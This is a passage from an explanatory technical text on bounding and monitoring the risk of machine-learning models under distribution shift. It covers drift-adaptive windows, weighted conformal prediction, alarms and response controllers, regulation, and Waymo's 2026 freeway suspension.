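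This standard costs more as the stream varies more. If the distribution jumps N times in T steps, the lowest total gap that any method can guarantee is of the order of

√((N + 1) T).

If N jumps divide the stream into N + 1 equal stretches, learning the right cutoff in a stretch of length L adds about √L to the total gap, and summing over the stretches gives the formula. For 10,000 steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the average gap is about 1 percentage point with no jumps, 2 points with three jumps and 10 points with 99. If the distribution jumps at every step, the formula gives 100 points and so guarantees nothing.

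Under gradual drift over T steps, the total gap depends on V, the sum of the distances between the score distributions at neighboring steps, where distance is the largest difference between the two cumulative distributions. Estimating the cutoff from the last w cases gives a sampling error of about 1/√w, and the distribution moves by about wV/T while those cases arrive. The best w makes these two errors equal, which gives a total gap of about V^(1/3) T^(2/3), plus the √T that learning adds even on a stable stream. With 10,000 steps and V = 1, the average gap is between 5 and 6 percentage points.

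Liang and colleagues' method comes close to these limits without being given N or V. On a stable stream, it recalculates its cutoff at longer and longer intervals, each time from the cases since the previous calculation. If the miss rate over some recent stretch is too far from 10% to be due to chance, it starts again with short intervals and new data. Its guarantee is weaker than ACI's in that it assumes the cases are independent. An operator who wants to know in advance how large the gap could be still has to assume a limit on N or V.

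## Bounding future risk by limiting the shift

To bound the risk on future cases, an operator has to assume a limit on how the distribution may change. The limit can apply to the speed of the change, the part of the distribution that changes, the direction in which the inputs move, or how regularly changes occur. Each kind of limit gives a different guarantee, and some wrong limits are easier for an operator to notice than others.

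### Limited speed and the choice of window

Suppose the risk changes by at most Δ per step, which holds if consecutive distributions are at most Δ apart in total variation distance. The operator estimates the current risk by averaging the losses on the last r labelled cases. A larger r reduces sampling error but includes older cases, from when the risk may have been different.

The sampling error is about c/√r, where c depends on the confidence required. The oldest case in the window is about r steps old, so the risk at that time differed from the current risk by at most about Δr. The average risk over the window can't differ by more than that either. Together,

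error ≤ c/√r + Δr.

The first term falls as r grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative, −c/(2r^(3/2)) + Δ, to zero gives the best window:

r = (c / (2Δ))^(2/3).

With c = 1 and Δ = 0.000004, c/(2Δ) is 125,000 and the best r is 2,500. The table compares this with other windows.

| Window (cases) | Sampling error (points) | Drift error (points) | Total (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.04 | 10.0 |
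| 2,500 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 40,000 | 0.5 | 16.0 | 16.5 |

If the filter made errors on 5% of the last 2,500 messages, its current risk is at most 8%. Over the next 10,000 steps, the risk can rise by at most 10,000 × 0.000004, or 4 percentage points, to at most 12%. These bounds use c = 1, which gives about 86% confidence by Hoeffding's inequality. For 95% confidence, c is 1.22, the best window is about 2,860 messages, and the bound after 10,000 steps rises to 12.4%.

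Under drift, the smallest possible error is proportional to Δ^(1/3), and a longer log doesn't reduce it as it would with a fixed distribution. The drift has to be eight times slower to halve the error. *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) cites an earlier proof that no method can improve on this rate. Estimating the whole distribution is much harder than estimating one risk. For a distribution over k possible values, *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) gives a best possible error of the order of (kΔ)^(1/3). With 1,000 values and the same Δ, that is about 16 percentage points, ignoring constants.

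Data can show that an assumed limit on the speed of shift is too low, but only over long stretches, since one case per step is too few to compare neighboring distributions. For example, the operator can compare two blocks of 2,500 cases that lie 10,000 steps apart. The assumed Δ allows a change of 4 points between them, and chance adds little more than 1 point, so a rise of 6 points would be strong evidence that Δ is too low.

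If the shift exceeds the assumed limit, the average over the window can understate the current risk. Suppose the risk jumps from 5% to 25%. After 250 more messages, the average over the last 2,500 is 7%, and the operator would conclude that the current risk is at most 10%.

### Windows that adapt to the drift

In *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, Mazzetto and Upfal (2023) consider it unrealistic to assume that Δ is known in advance, so their method chooses the window without it. The method starts with the most recent case and keeps doubling the window while the estimates from the last r cases and the last 2r cases agree to within sampling error. A larger disagreement means that the distribution has changed noticeably, so the method stops at r.

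Han and colleagues use a related method to estimate the risk of one fixed model. For each window, they compare the average loss with the average over every shorter window, and they attribute any difference beyond the combined sampling margins to drift. They then choose the window with the smallest sum of excess and sampling margin. Suppose that 5,000 steps ago the risk rose from 5% to 15%. The average loss is about 15% over the last 5,000 cases but only 7.5% over the last 20,000. This gap is too large to be due to chance, so the method chooses a shorter window. Because the margins are wide, that window may still include some cases from before the change.

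With high probability, the resulting error is at most a modest multiple of the error from the best window. If the risk changes by at most Δ per step, this error is on the order of Δ^(1/3), even though the operator never specifies Δ.

But the operator doesn't know the size of the error, because the error of the best window depends on the unknown drift. If the risk jumped at the latest step, the only window without outdated cases contains a single case, and the guarantee allows an error of up to 100 points. Adaptive windows estimate the present risk about as well as is possible from the log, but bounding the risk 10,000 steps later still requires adding 10,000Δ, and the operator has to get Δ from somewhere else.

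Banks face this problem when they forecast how much they could lose. Li, Lyu and Wang (2026) note in *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* that financial regulations require a window of at least 250 observations but don't specify its length beyond that. In their tests on market data, adaptive windows responded faster than fixed windows to the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic. But an adaptive window can shrink only after the unusual losses have begun.

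### How much coverage drift can cost

A limit on the speed of drift also gives a guarantee for prediction sets. Ordinary conformal prediction requires exchangeable data, meaning that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. Drift violates this condition because it makes the order matter. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) calculates how much coverage the sets can lose as a result.

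They give each calibration case i a weight w_i between 0 and 1, which the operator must fix without looking at the data. The new case has a weight of 1. The cutoff is the score below which 90% of the total weight lies, with the new case counted as if its score were infinite. If the target miss rate is α, then

coverage ≥ 1 − α − sum over all calibration cases of (share of the total weight × d_i).

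Here d_i measures how much case i's position in the stream matters. It is the total variation distance between the distribution of the sequence of scores and its distribution after case i and the new case swap places. If the cases are independent, d_i is at most twice the total variation distance between the distributions of case i and the new case.

Cases similar to the new one should therefore get the most weight. In a time series, those are usually the recent ones, as *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) suggests. A simple way to do this is to multiply the weight by a factor ρ for every step into the past. If the distribution then moves by at most ε per step, the loss of coverage is at most 2ε/(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.99 and ε = 0.0001, the loss is at most 2 percentage points, so prediction sets with a 90% target have at least an 88% chance of covering the next case. For a case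 h steps further ahead, the distance from each past case can grow by εh, so the possible loss grows by 2εh. After 400 more steps, the guaranteed coverage falls to 80%.

If the distribution instead jumped k steps ago and has been stable since, the loss is at most ρ^k. With ρ = 0.99, this bound is 37 percentage points after 100 steps and 5 after 300. Immediately after the jump, the bound is 100 points, so there is no guarantee. A smaller ρ discounts old cases faster but leaves fewer cases to determine the cutoff. If ρ is below 0.9, the new case alone has more than 10% of the total weight, so a set with a 90% target has to include every possible label.

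Small changes that don't accumulate reduce coverage only slightly, even with equal weights. If the probability of a label alternates between 49% and 51%, ordinary conformal prediction with a 90% target still covers at least 86% of cases. Drift in an input that the model ignores may not reduce coverage at all, because coverage depends only on the scores. On Australian electricity data, coverage under ordinary conformal prediction stayed far below 90% for a long stretch, while the weighted version stayed close to 90%.

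The inequality holds for any data, but calculating the loss requires knowing the distances. Barber and colleagues think rough knowledge, such as knowing that the drift is gradual, is often enough to choose sensible weights. They leave open whether one can tell from the data when the loss is large.

### Limiting the source: only the inputs change

If the operator can assume a pure covariate shift, the speed of the change no longer matters. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) gives each calibration score the importance weight of its input and takes the cutoff from the weighted scores, again treating the new case's score as infinite. If the weights are correct, the new case has at least the target coverage. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) applies the same approach to label shift.

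Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by airplane wing sections. They created a covariate shift by resampling the test cases, so they knew the true weights. With a target of 90%, ordinary conformal prediction averaged 90.2% coverage without the shift and 82.2% with it. Weighting raised coverage under the shift to 90.8%.

Coverage varied more from trial to trial with weighting, because a few heavily weighted cases largely determine the cutoff. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of cases is

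(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

After the influx of teenagers, 900 of the first chatbot's calibration cases each had a weight of about 0.56 and the other 100 each had a weight of 5, so all 1,000 together were only as informative as 360 unweighted cases.

These weights apply to one particular new distribution. For a guarantee about the future, the operator needs to know the future mix of inputs, perhaps because the company has decided to open the chatbot to schools. If the operator knows only that no weight will exceed some ceiling B, a cruder bound is available. The new risk is the average of weight × loss under P_0, so

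R_t ≤ B × R_0.

With B = 5, a filter with a source risk of 3.8% will never have a future risk above 19%, however suddenly the inputs change. The actual risk after the teenagers arrived was 11%. But the operator also has to estimate the source risk, R_0. With 1,000 calibration cases, Hoeffding's margin of 3.9 points raises an estimate of 3.8% to an upper bound of 7.7%, and multiplying by 5 gives a bound of 38.5% on future risk.

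Without a ceiling on the weights, the calibration data could be almost useless. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) shows that with a ceiling of B, m calibration cases count as only m/B in the worst case. This result concerns the coverage of the sets that developers obtain from their one calibration sample. The 2019 guarantee instead averages over all the samples they might have drawn, and even without a shift, about half of those samples give sets with less than the target coverage.

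A bound based on the largest weight can be too pessimistic. Pournaderi considers a group that makes up 0.05% of the old population and 1% of the new one. Its members have a weight of about 21, so under that bound 21,000 calibration cases would count as 1,000. But with a target miss rate of 5%, the average weight among the 5% of new cases with the largest weights matters most. That average is 5.2, so the 21,000 cases count as about 4,000.

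Unlabelled inputs can show that some weights are higher than expected, but they can't set an upper bound on the weights, because an input too rare to appear in the sample may have an even higher weight. They also can't reveal a concept shift such as the ban on lock-picking questions, because that shift leaves every weight at 1.

### When a valid method has to refuse

A system that can pass difficult cases to a person can reduce its errors by answering less often. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, control the expected loss on the cases a model handles itself, first for exchangeable data and then under covariate shift. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, object that a system can easily meet a guarantee that covers only errors by declining nearly every case. They therefore require that at most a share α of the system's answers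 be wrong and also that it answer at least a share β of the new cases.

Given labelled old cases and unlabelled new ones, the method either certifies a threshold as meeting both requirements or certifies none. A method is valid if, in every situation the assumptions allow, it issues a false certificate with probability at most δ.

Liu, Qiao and colleagues prove that a ceiling on the weights is not enough if the weights are unknown. With α and β both at 50%, and however many cases of each kind the method has, there is a situation in which a suitable threshold exists but a valid method refuses at least half the time. The ceiling limits how much more common an input can become, but not which inputs become more common. When there are so many possible inputs that hardly any appears in both samples, these can't be identified from the data either.

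One remedy is to assume that the inputs fall into groups chosen in advance and that all inputs in a group have the same weight. The method can then estimate one weight per group, but it needs a lot of data. In 1,024 simulated settings, a method that knew the true weights issued certificates in 583, while the method that estimated them issued certificates in only 8. Neither issued a false certificate. In one setting, the method that estimated the weights needed 64 times as many cases as the other before it certified every time, although the two methods also differed in other ways.

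Another test used two language models, with questions about Wikipedia articles as the old data and questions about news articles as the new data. To be certified, a model had to answer at least 60% of the news questions, with at most 10% of its answers wrong. The method certified neither model in any of the 2,000 runs. Labels examined afterwards suggest that this was correct, because at a 10% error rate the two models could have answered only about 5% and 21% of the questions. A simpler method that treated its estimates as exact certified the weaker model in 99.9% of runs, and about 28% of that model's answers were wrong.

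### Sensitivity along the direction of drift

Weights describe how often each input occurs. When inputs drift incrementally, as with an aging sensor, one can instead consider how strongly the model responds to the drift. *Jacobian-Velocity Bounds for Deployment Risk Under Covariate Drift* (Landers, 2026) bounds how much the risk of an unchanging model fluctuates over a period of length T.

Let s be the typical speed at which the model's score changes because the inputs are moving. (Formally, it is the root mean square of the model's sensitivity to each input, multiplied by the velocity of that input and added up.) Inputs can move fast without affecting s if the model is insensitive to that direction. Let β be the most that the expected loss can change per unit of change in the score. Then

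standard deviation of the risk over the period ≤ β × s × T / π.

The proof has two steps. First, a curve that never changes quickly stays close to its own average, and Wirtinger's inequality gives the factor T/π. Second, the risk changes at most β times as fast as the score.

Suppose a thermometer's readings drift by 0.1 degrees per day, and each degree changes the model's score by 0.02. Then s is 0.002 per day. With β = 1, the standard deviation of the risk over 100 days is at most 0.2/π, or 6.4 percentage points. A risk that rose steadily by 0.2 points per day would have a standard deviation of 5.8 points, so the bound is fairly tight here. The bound doesn't limit the average risk, which could be high throughout. But the same assumptions limit the total rise to β × s × T, or 20 points. An operator who knows the risk at the start can add 20 points to it to get an upper bound for the whole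 period.

The assumption about β is stronger than assuming covariate shift. Under covariate shift, the correct answer for each input never changes, but the inputs may move to a region where the answers are different. For example, a model that gives every input the same score has s = 0, yet its risk changes when the messages go from mostly harmless to mostly harmful. Landers therefore derives a second version of the bound with a remainder term for changes in the loss that don't come from changes in the score.

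A simulation shows how much the remainder can matter. The inputs moved steadily in one direction, and Landers trained the model to be insensitive to that movement. When the probability of the label was the same for every input, this training reduced the variance of the risk from about 0.009 to almost zero. The variance was 0.0055 when the probability rose steeply along the path, although the model was still insensitive. In all 400 runs in which the probability varied along the path, the risk stayed within the bound that includes the remainder but not within the one that omits it. Estimating the remainder requires knowing how the labels vary along the future path, which can't be learned from unlabelled inputs. The theory does not cover concept shift.

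The main experiment used 16 gas sensors whose readings drifted over three years. A model had to use 128 measurements to identify which of five gases was present. The data came in ten chronological batches. The first two were used for training, the next three for choosing settings, and the last five, with 8,523 cases, for the final test. Landers estimated four directions of drift from the first five batches, after removing the effect of gas concentration. Training then penalized the model for sensitivity to those directions.

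The loss in the table is cross-entropy, which is highest for confident wrong answers. Assigning each of the five gases a probability of 20% gives a loss of 1.61.

| Penalty on sensitivity | Average loss | Variance of the loss between batches | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.15 | 0.65 | 58% |
| Only along the drift | 1.24 | 0.34 | 68% |
| Equal in all directions | 1.27 | 0.02 | 50% |
| Strong along the drift, very weak elsewhere | 0.99 | 0.18 | 66% |
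| Strong along the drift, moderate elsewhere | 0.97 | 0.04 | 60% |

Penalizing four random directions instead gave an average loss of 2.12, hardly better than no penalty, so the estimated directions did carry useful information about later drift. Even the most accurate model was wrong on about a third of cases. The experiment supports the training method but does not produce a numerical bound that an operator could have relied on beforehand.

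The approach depends on future drift following the same directions as past drift. In two further datasets, on air quality and electricity use, directions estimated before deployment accounted for more than 90% of the later movement in the average inputs. But the penalty reduced the variance of the risk in only four of ten runs on the air quality data, and random directions worked about as well as the estimated ones on the electricity data. An operator can check the directions against new inputs without labels, but a new sensor could immediately drift in a different direction.

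### Learning the pattern, or counting the jumps

Some changes are large and fast but follow a pattern. In prospective learning, developers train a model to learn how the distribution changes so that it predicts well at future times. This produces a different decision rule for each future time, and the simplest way to do it is to add the date or step number to the inputs. The majority predictor described earlier was wrong every time on labels that alternated between 1 and 0. A predictor that also uses whether the step number is odd or even can get them all right.

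For the chatbot, the school calendar could play this role. If teenagers send half of the messages during every holiday, the company can expect a risk of 11% in the next one and 3.8% afterwards, and it can prepare a different threshold for the holidays. This works only if the process behind the changes stays the same. The company can test the pattern by leaving out the latest holidays and predicting them from earlier ones, but three years of data contain only three summers, no matter how many messages were logged. If an exam scandal or a rival chatbot changes what teenagers do next summer, the forecast will be wrong from the first day of the holiday.

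When changes have no visible pattern, an operator may treat them as independent random events, as in the earlier example of 1,000 steps without a jump. If each month has the same probability p of a harmful jump, the probability of 36 months without one is (1 − p)^36. It falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/36) ≈ 8%.

So with 95% confidence, p is at most 8% per month. At that rate, the probability of at least one harmful jump in the next year is 63%. Even after three years without a harmful jump, one in the fourth year could therefore be more likely than not. To lower the limit on p to 1% per month, the operator would need 298 months without a jump, or almost 25 years.

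A weaker claim needs less data. If the risks of the past 36 months and the next one are exchangeable, each of the 37 is equally likely to be the highest, so the probability that next month sets a new high is at most 1/37, or 2.7%. This figure is an average over all the histories the operator might have seen, while the 8% is the largest monthly probability consistent with the history the operator did see. For a whole year, the probability of a new high is at most 12/48, or 25%.

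Pooling data from many deployments helps less with the shortage of months when the deployments can fail together. A hundred similar chatbots provide 300 months of data in one quarter, but if someone publishes an attack that works on all of them, those 300 months provide little more evidence than three. The data can reveal some failures of these assumptions. For example, if the risk rises steadily, nearly every month sets a new record, which would be very improbable if the months were exchangeable. A change in how often jumps occur is much harder to notice, because 36 months contain few jumps.

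### Where a credible limit can come from

The two-stream argument implies that past data can't verify any of these limits in advance. A skeptic could conclude that a 12% bound is no more reliable than the guess about Δ it depends on.

That criticism is fair when the guess comes only from the log. Choosing a larger Δ to be cautious doesn't solve the problem, because the bound quickly becomes useless. With a Δ ten times higher, 0.00004, the best window shrinks to about 540 cases and its error grows to 6.5 points. The bound after 10,000 steps rises from 12% to about 51%. The operator could get a useful bound for a shorter period, such as 15.5% after 1,000 steps, but would have to label new cases more often.

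Reasons for assuming a limit on the shift can be much stronger when they come from outside the log. Physics may limit how fast a sensor ages, and a laboratory can measure this by deliberately aging a few sensors. An organization's procedures may fix when a change can happen, as when a hospital replaces scanners only on announced dates. Each of these arguments covers only the mechanism it describes. A limit on sensor aging doesn't prevent a cable from breaking, and a schedule for scanners doesn't affect which patients arrive.

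The most reliable limits are those the operator enforces. Suppose the company opens its chatbot in a new country but caps that country's share at 2% of all messages. If the risk on the other messages is at most 8%, the overall risk is at most 0.98 × 8% + 2%, or about 9.8%, even if the filter gets every new message wrong. The company doesn't have to predict anything about the new users, but it still has to assume that the old users don't change.

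Once the system is running, the operator can test the bound on risk that follows from a limit on the shift. The betting test from Timans and colleagues works with a bound that rises on a fixed schedule, such as 8% now and 12% after 10,000 steps, because the gambler can't expect to gain at any step where the risk is within the bound. If the risk jumps to 30% when the bound is 12%, a gambler who starts at the jump with a well-chosen bet needs about 20 labelled cases to reach the alarm level for a 10% false alarm rate. The alarm would show that at least one assumption behind the bound was false, but it would come too late for the users affected by those cases.

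## Safety assurance for a system in operation

An alarm protects later users only if someone acts on it. When the distribution is likely to change, an operator should decide before deployment which cases the safety claim covers, how to detect when the claim no longer holds, and what to do then.

### A claim that can expire

For the chatbot filter, such an assurance could have four parts:

1. The claim is that the filter's risk will be at most 12% over the next 10,000 messages, provided that the content policy stays the same, the chatbot opens in no new country and the risk drifts no faster than assumed.
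2. The monitor is a betting test on a random 1% of messages, which staff label.
3. The fallback is a restricted mode in which the chatbot discusses only a short list of harmless topics.
4. The rule is that the engineer on duty switches to the restricted mode within an hour if the monitor raises an alarm or one of the conditions no longer holds.

Checking the conditions can reveal a problem before the monitor does. For example, the company wrote the lock-picking ban and knows its date, so the claim lapses that day, before errors accumulate. At 1,000 messages a day, the claim also expires after ten days, and staff then need new labels to renew it.

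Companies that run driverless cars call the stated conditions an operational design domain. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* informed a California regulator that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles had approved a larger domain in November 2025, adding San Diego and Sacramento. Waymo also prepares a safety case before it releases a new configuration. This is a formal argument, supported by test results, that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. The company uses later crash statistics to check whether its process for judging that risk works.

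### Extra errors before the response

Until someone responds, users bear the excess risk. If the risk stays above its limit by a constant amount, then

expected extra errors = number of cases before the response × excess risk.

In the test on photographs with more and more outliers, the wealth process with a 50-step window took 349 steps on average to detect a violation. At a constant excess error rate of 10 percentage points, that delay would cause about 35 extra errors. If staff took another 100 cases to respond, there would be ten more. If staff labelled only 1% of cases, collecting 349 labels would take 34,900 cases, with about 3,500 extra errors.

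A slight violation can cause more extra errors before the alarm than a severe one. With a limit of 10%, a well-chosen bet and no quiet period, the gambler detects a risk of 15% in about 190 steps, which allows about 9.5 extra errors. A risk of 30% takes about 15 steps to detect, which allows about three. For small violations, halving the excess risk roughly quadruples the delay.

Whether 35 extra errors are tolerable depends on their consequences. If the filter blocks a harmless question, the user can rephrase it or appeal. But if one error in 1,000 killed someone, 35 extra errors would mean a 3.5% probability of a death before the alarm.

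The betting test can't raise an alarm before the first error, so if every error is a catastrophe, it can't warn of the first one. A correct decision never increases the gambler's wealth, so the wealth can't grow until an error occurs. With a very low limit, a single error may be enough evidence for an alarm.

The operator can instead count near misses, such as a car entering a closed lane without hitting anyone, as losses. Near misses are more common than accidents and do less harm, so they can provide a warning in time. The operator has to assume that near misses and accidents rise together.

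Another is to release a new version to a few users first. Suppose a faulty update raises the filter's risk from 10% to 30%, staff can label ten messages a day, and each label takes three days to arrive. The monitor needs about 15 labels to raise an alarm, so the alarm comes after four and a half days. If all 1,000 daily messages go through the new version, the fault causes 4,500 × 0.20, or 900, extra errors by then. If only ten messages a day go through it and staff label them all, the alarm comes at the same time, after only nine extra errors. A staged release protects users from faults in the update, but not from a change in the world after everyone has switched.

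### Choosing a response

The right response depends on what has changed. The table lists five responses and the cost, in arbitrary units, that Lamaakal and colleagues assign to each. One label costs 0.05 on the same scale, so retraining costs as much as 240 labels.

| Response | What it does | When it fails | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibrate | Changes how scores translate into probabilities | The scores rank cases wrongly | 0.2 |
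| Abstain or hand over to a person | Leaves selected cases to someone else | The model is confidently wrong, or too few people are available | 0.3 |
| Adapt to new inputs | Adjusts the model without labels | The correct answers have changed | 1.0 |
| Roll back | Restores an earlier, tested model | The world has changed, not the model | 1.5 |
| Retrain | Fits the model to newer data | There are too few new labels | 12.0 |

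After the lock-picking ban, neither recalibrating the filter nor handing over only uncertain cases would help, because the filter gives lock-picking questions the same low scores as harmless ones. The company would have to retrain the filter or add a separate rule for lock-picking.

Operators can stop the system as a last resort, but stopping can itself be dangerous. While a lender can postpone a decision until the next day, a driverless car can't safely stop in a freeway lane.

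Lamaakal and colleagues' controller chooses among these responses automatically. It tracks changes in the inputs, in the model's uncertainty and, once labels arrive, in its calibration. From these signals, it estimates the probability of a covariate shift, a concept shift, a shift in one subgroup or no shift. It then checks whether its upper bound on the average loss in a recent window is within the limit. If so, it chooses the response with the highest expected net benefit among those that need few resources. If not, it hands cases over to people and schedules a rollback or retraining. Rollback and retraining each require a waiting period before the next use, which prevents continual retraining.

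The researchers tested it on tissue images from a sequence of hospitals, with a risk limit of 20% and labels that arrived 50 steps late. A violation is a time step at which the risk exceeds the limit.

| Method | Violations | Recovery time (steps) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms without any response | 46 | 210 | 3.2 |
| Constant adaptation | 3 | 74 | 58.0 |
| Retraining on a schedule | 9 | 96 | 41.5 |
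| Controller without the upper bound | 7 | 98 | 18.7 |
| Full controller | 0 | 62 | 24.6 |

These figures are hard to reconcile. Lamaakal and colleagues define recovery time as the number of steps until the risk is back within its limit, so a system with no violations should have a recovery time of zero, not 62. The comparison supports acting on alarms, but it is weak evidence that the controller prevents all violations.

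The controller leaves a model running only while there is strong evidence of safety, whereas the monitor from Timans and colleagues leaves it running until there is strong evidence of harm. If labels are scarce, the monitor misses violations and the controller hands over cases unnecessarily. The controller is better suited to severe harm, but it can need many labels to avoid handing over cases. By its formula, 200 labels without an error still give an upper bound of about 27% after 1,000 steps, so it would have to hand over cases. It would need about 370 error-free labels to get the bound below 20%. Even then, the bound covers a window that ended 50 steps earlier.

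Rahman and Tabassum designed a simpler controller for the loan model described earlier. Once a year, it measures how much the loan applications have changed and responds as follows:

- If the change is small, it does nothing.
- If the change is moderate, it recalibrates the model, but only if the predicted default rates have become too inaccurate.
- If the change is large, it retrains the model, and also recalibrates it if either the predicted rates or the ranking of borrowers has become too poor.

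Retraining costs five units and recalibrating costs one. Over nine years, the controller cost 12 units, while retraining every year cost 45. The controller's one retraining and two recalibrations add up to seven, so its total probably includes the initial training. The model's performance also varied slightly less from year to year with the controller than with annual retraining, but the confidence intervals overlap almost entirely. Recalibrating every year improved the average accuracy of the predicted default rates but made performance less stable than doing nothing.

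The rule does nothing if the applications have hardly changed, even when the labels show that the model has stopped working. A concept shift like the lock-picking ban would therefore never trigger a response. An operator can close this serious gap by letting a measured rise in risk trigger a response on its own.

### When predictions change the stream

A response can cause the next shift. Suppose a hospital's model predicts that 40 of 100 patients will die, and doctors treat the patients so well that only 10 die. A monitor that compares predictions with outcomes would flag the model as overestimating the risk. Van Amsterdam and co-authors consider this kind of shift a sign of success. But if the hospital retrains the model on these outcomes without recording the treatment, the new model will predict a death rate of 10%. Doctors who trust it may then give similar patients less care, and deaths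 could rise again.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call predictions that influence their own outcomes performative, in *Performative Prediction*. They study what happens when developers repeatedly retrain a model on the data that its previous version helped to produce. For example, suppose that drivers avoid a bridge when an app forecasts a long crossing, so that

actual time = 45 minutes − 0.5 × forecast.

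If the app forecasts 20 minutes, the actual time is 35. If it then forecasts 35, the actual time is 27.5, and a forecast of 27.5 then gives an actual time of about 31. The forecasts approach 30 minutes, where the forecast and the actual time agree.

If drivers react more strongly, retraining makes the forecasts worse. If the actual time is 66 − 1.2 × forecast, a forecast of 30 would again be correct, but a forecast of 25 leads to an actual time of 36. When each actual time becomes the next forecast, the following times are 22.8 and 38.6, and the error grows by 20% with each update. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that repeated retraining settles on one model if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the loss function has a suitable shape. That model may still not have the lowest risk once its effects on the data are included.

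Decisions can also determine which labels exist. A lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so it can't tell from its log whether the model has become too strict. It could get some of these labels by approving a small random share of the applicants it would normally reject, but it would have to accept some losses.

Retraining also leaves the operator with little evidence about the new model. If staff label ten messages a day and the company retrains the filter every month, each version gets about 300 labels. Hoeffding's margin is then about 7.1 percentage points, compared with 3.9 for 1,000 labels. The company can test the new version on labelled messages that it did not use for training, but those from before the retraining come from an older distribution. If the limit on false alarms is to cover the whole service, the company also has to divide it among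 the monitors of successive versions.

Waymo faces the same problem. It pools the miles driven with all its software releases because smaller groups would give less precise crash rates. The resulting average is precise and gives recent releases more weight because the fleet has grown, but it does not show how safe the latest release is.

### What official rules require

Regulators have begun to address planned changes to models. In the United States, medical device manufacturers normally need a new review before making a significant change to a device. Under a 2022 law, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer may then make the planned changes without another review. FDA guidance recommends that the plan describe each change, the method for developing and testing it, and its benefits and risks. A manufacturer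 could therefore get advance permission to retrain a hospital model on data from new scanners. The plan governs changes to the device but can't limit how patients or scanners change.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers high-risk systems such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. The duties for these systems are among the last to take effect. Providers must systematically collect and analyze data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime to check that it still complies with the law. If a system continues to learn, they must reduce the risk that biased outputs influence its future inputs. Changes the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not require another assessment.

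The International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for road vehicles, in 2024. It covers the safety of AI components during development and after release, and relies on a safety argument for each system. The specification is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding.

None of the three specifies a general limit on drift, detection delay or false alarms. Manufacturers have to propose and defend their own figures, so the limits can differ between a scanner and a car. But two companies can monitor their systems as required and still expose users to very different numbers of errors before an alarm.

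California's rules for driverless cars include a fallback for public safety issues. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, when an area is closed to the cars because of such an issue, those inside must leave and no others may enter. The rules also require companies to report more data.

### Waymo's freeway pause

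In September 2026, Waymo reported that over more than 270 million driverless miles through the end of June, its cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82%. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety independently found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile over about 50 million miles. However, Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets, so the 82% figure is little evidence of how safe they are on freeways.

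Waymo's cars had already had problems on freeways by then. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes six incidents in April in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo said the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both. The company restricted freeway driving again, began updating the software on June 16 and started returning to freeways on June 25.

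The problem continued after the June update. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, describes a later recall filing that lists eight entries into closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6. Waymo narrowed the conditions for freeway driving on November 6, but three more cars entered a closed area on November 9. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that in one of the earlier incidents, on November 5, three cars drove into a construction zone. The next day, another car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic.

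On November 11, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and the company paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the DMV cited the cars' repeated entries into construction zones, which had continued despite an earlier restriction and corrective measures.

None of the 11 entries in the later filing caused a collision or an injury, so they did not affect the crash statistics. Even if each had injured someone, the effect would have been small. A reduction of 841 injury crashes, or 82%, implies about 185 for Waymo and 1,026 for human drivers, and adding 11 to Waymo's total would lower the reduction only to 81%. The injury crash rate averaged over all driving can therefore stay low while cars repeatedly fail in one rare and dangerous situation.

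The sources do not attribute the entries to a distribution shift, and by November construction closures were no longer unforeseen. The counts don't show whether the June update made entries less frequent, because they leave out the closures that cars handled correctly. They do show that resuming service after a software update is not evidence that the update worked. Something similar may have happened with school buses. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports an investigation into cars that passed stopped buses, mostly after Waymo said it had deployed a remedy.

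On November 20, Waymo was still working on a remedy to keep its cars out of closed lanes. California will keep its ban until the company shows that its fixes work. That evidence has to come from closures, so more miles on ordinary roads would add little. To show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need them to encounter about 3,000 closures without entering any, and those closures would have to resemble future ones. Waymo is continuing its freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel, who can take over if a car heads for a closed lane.
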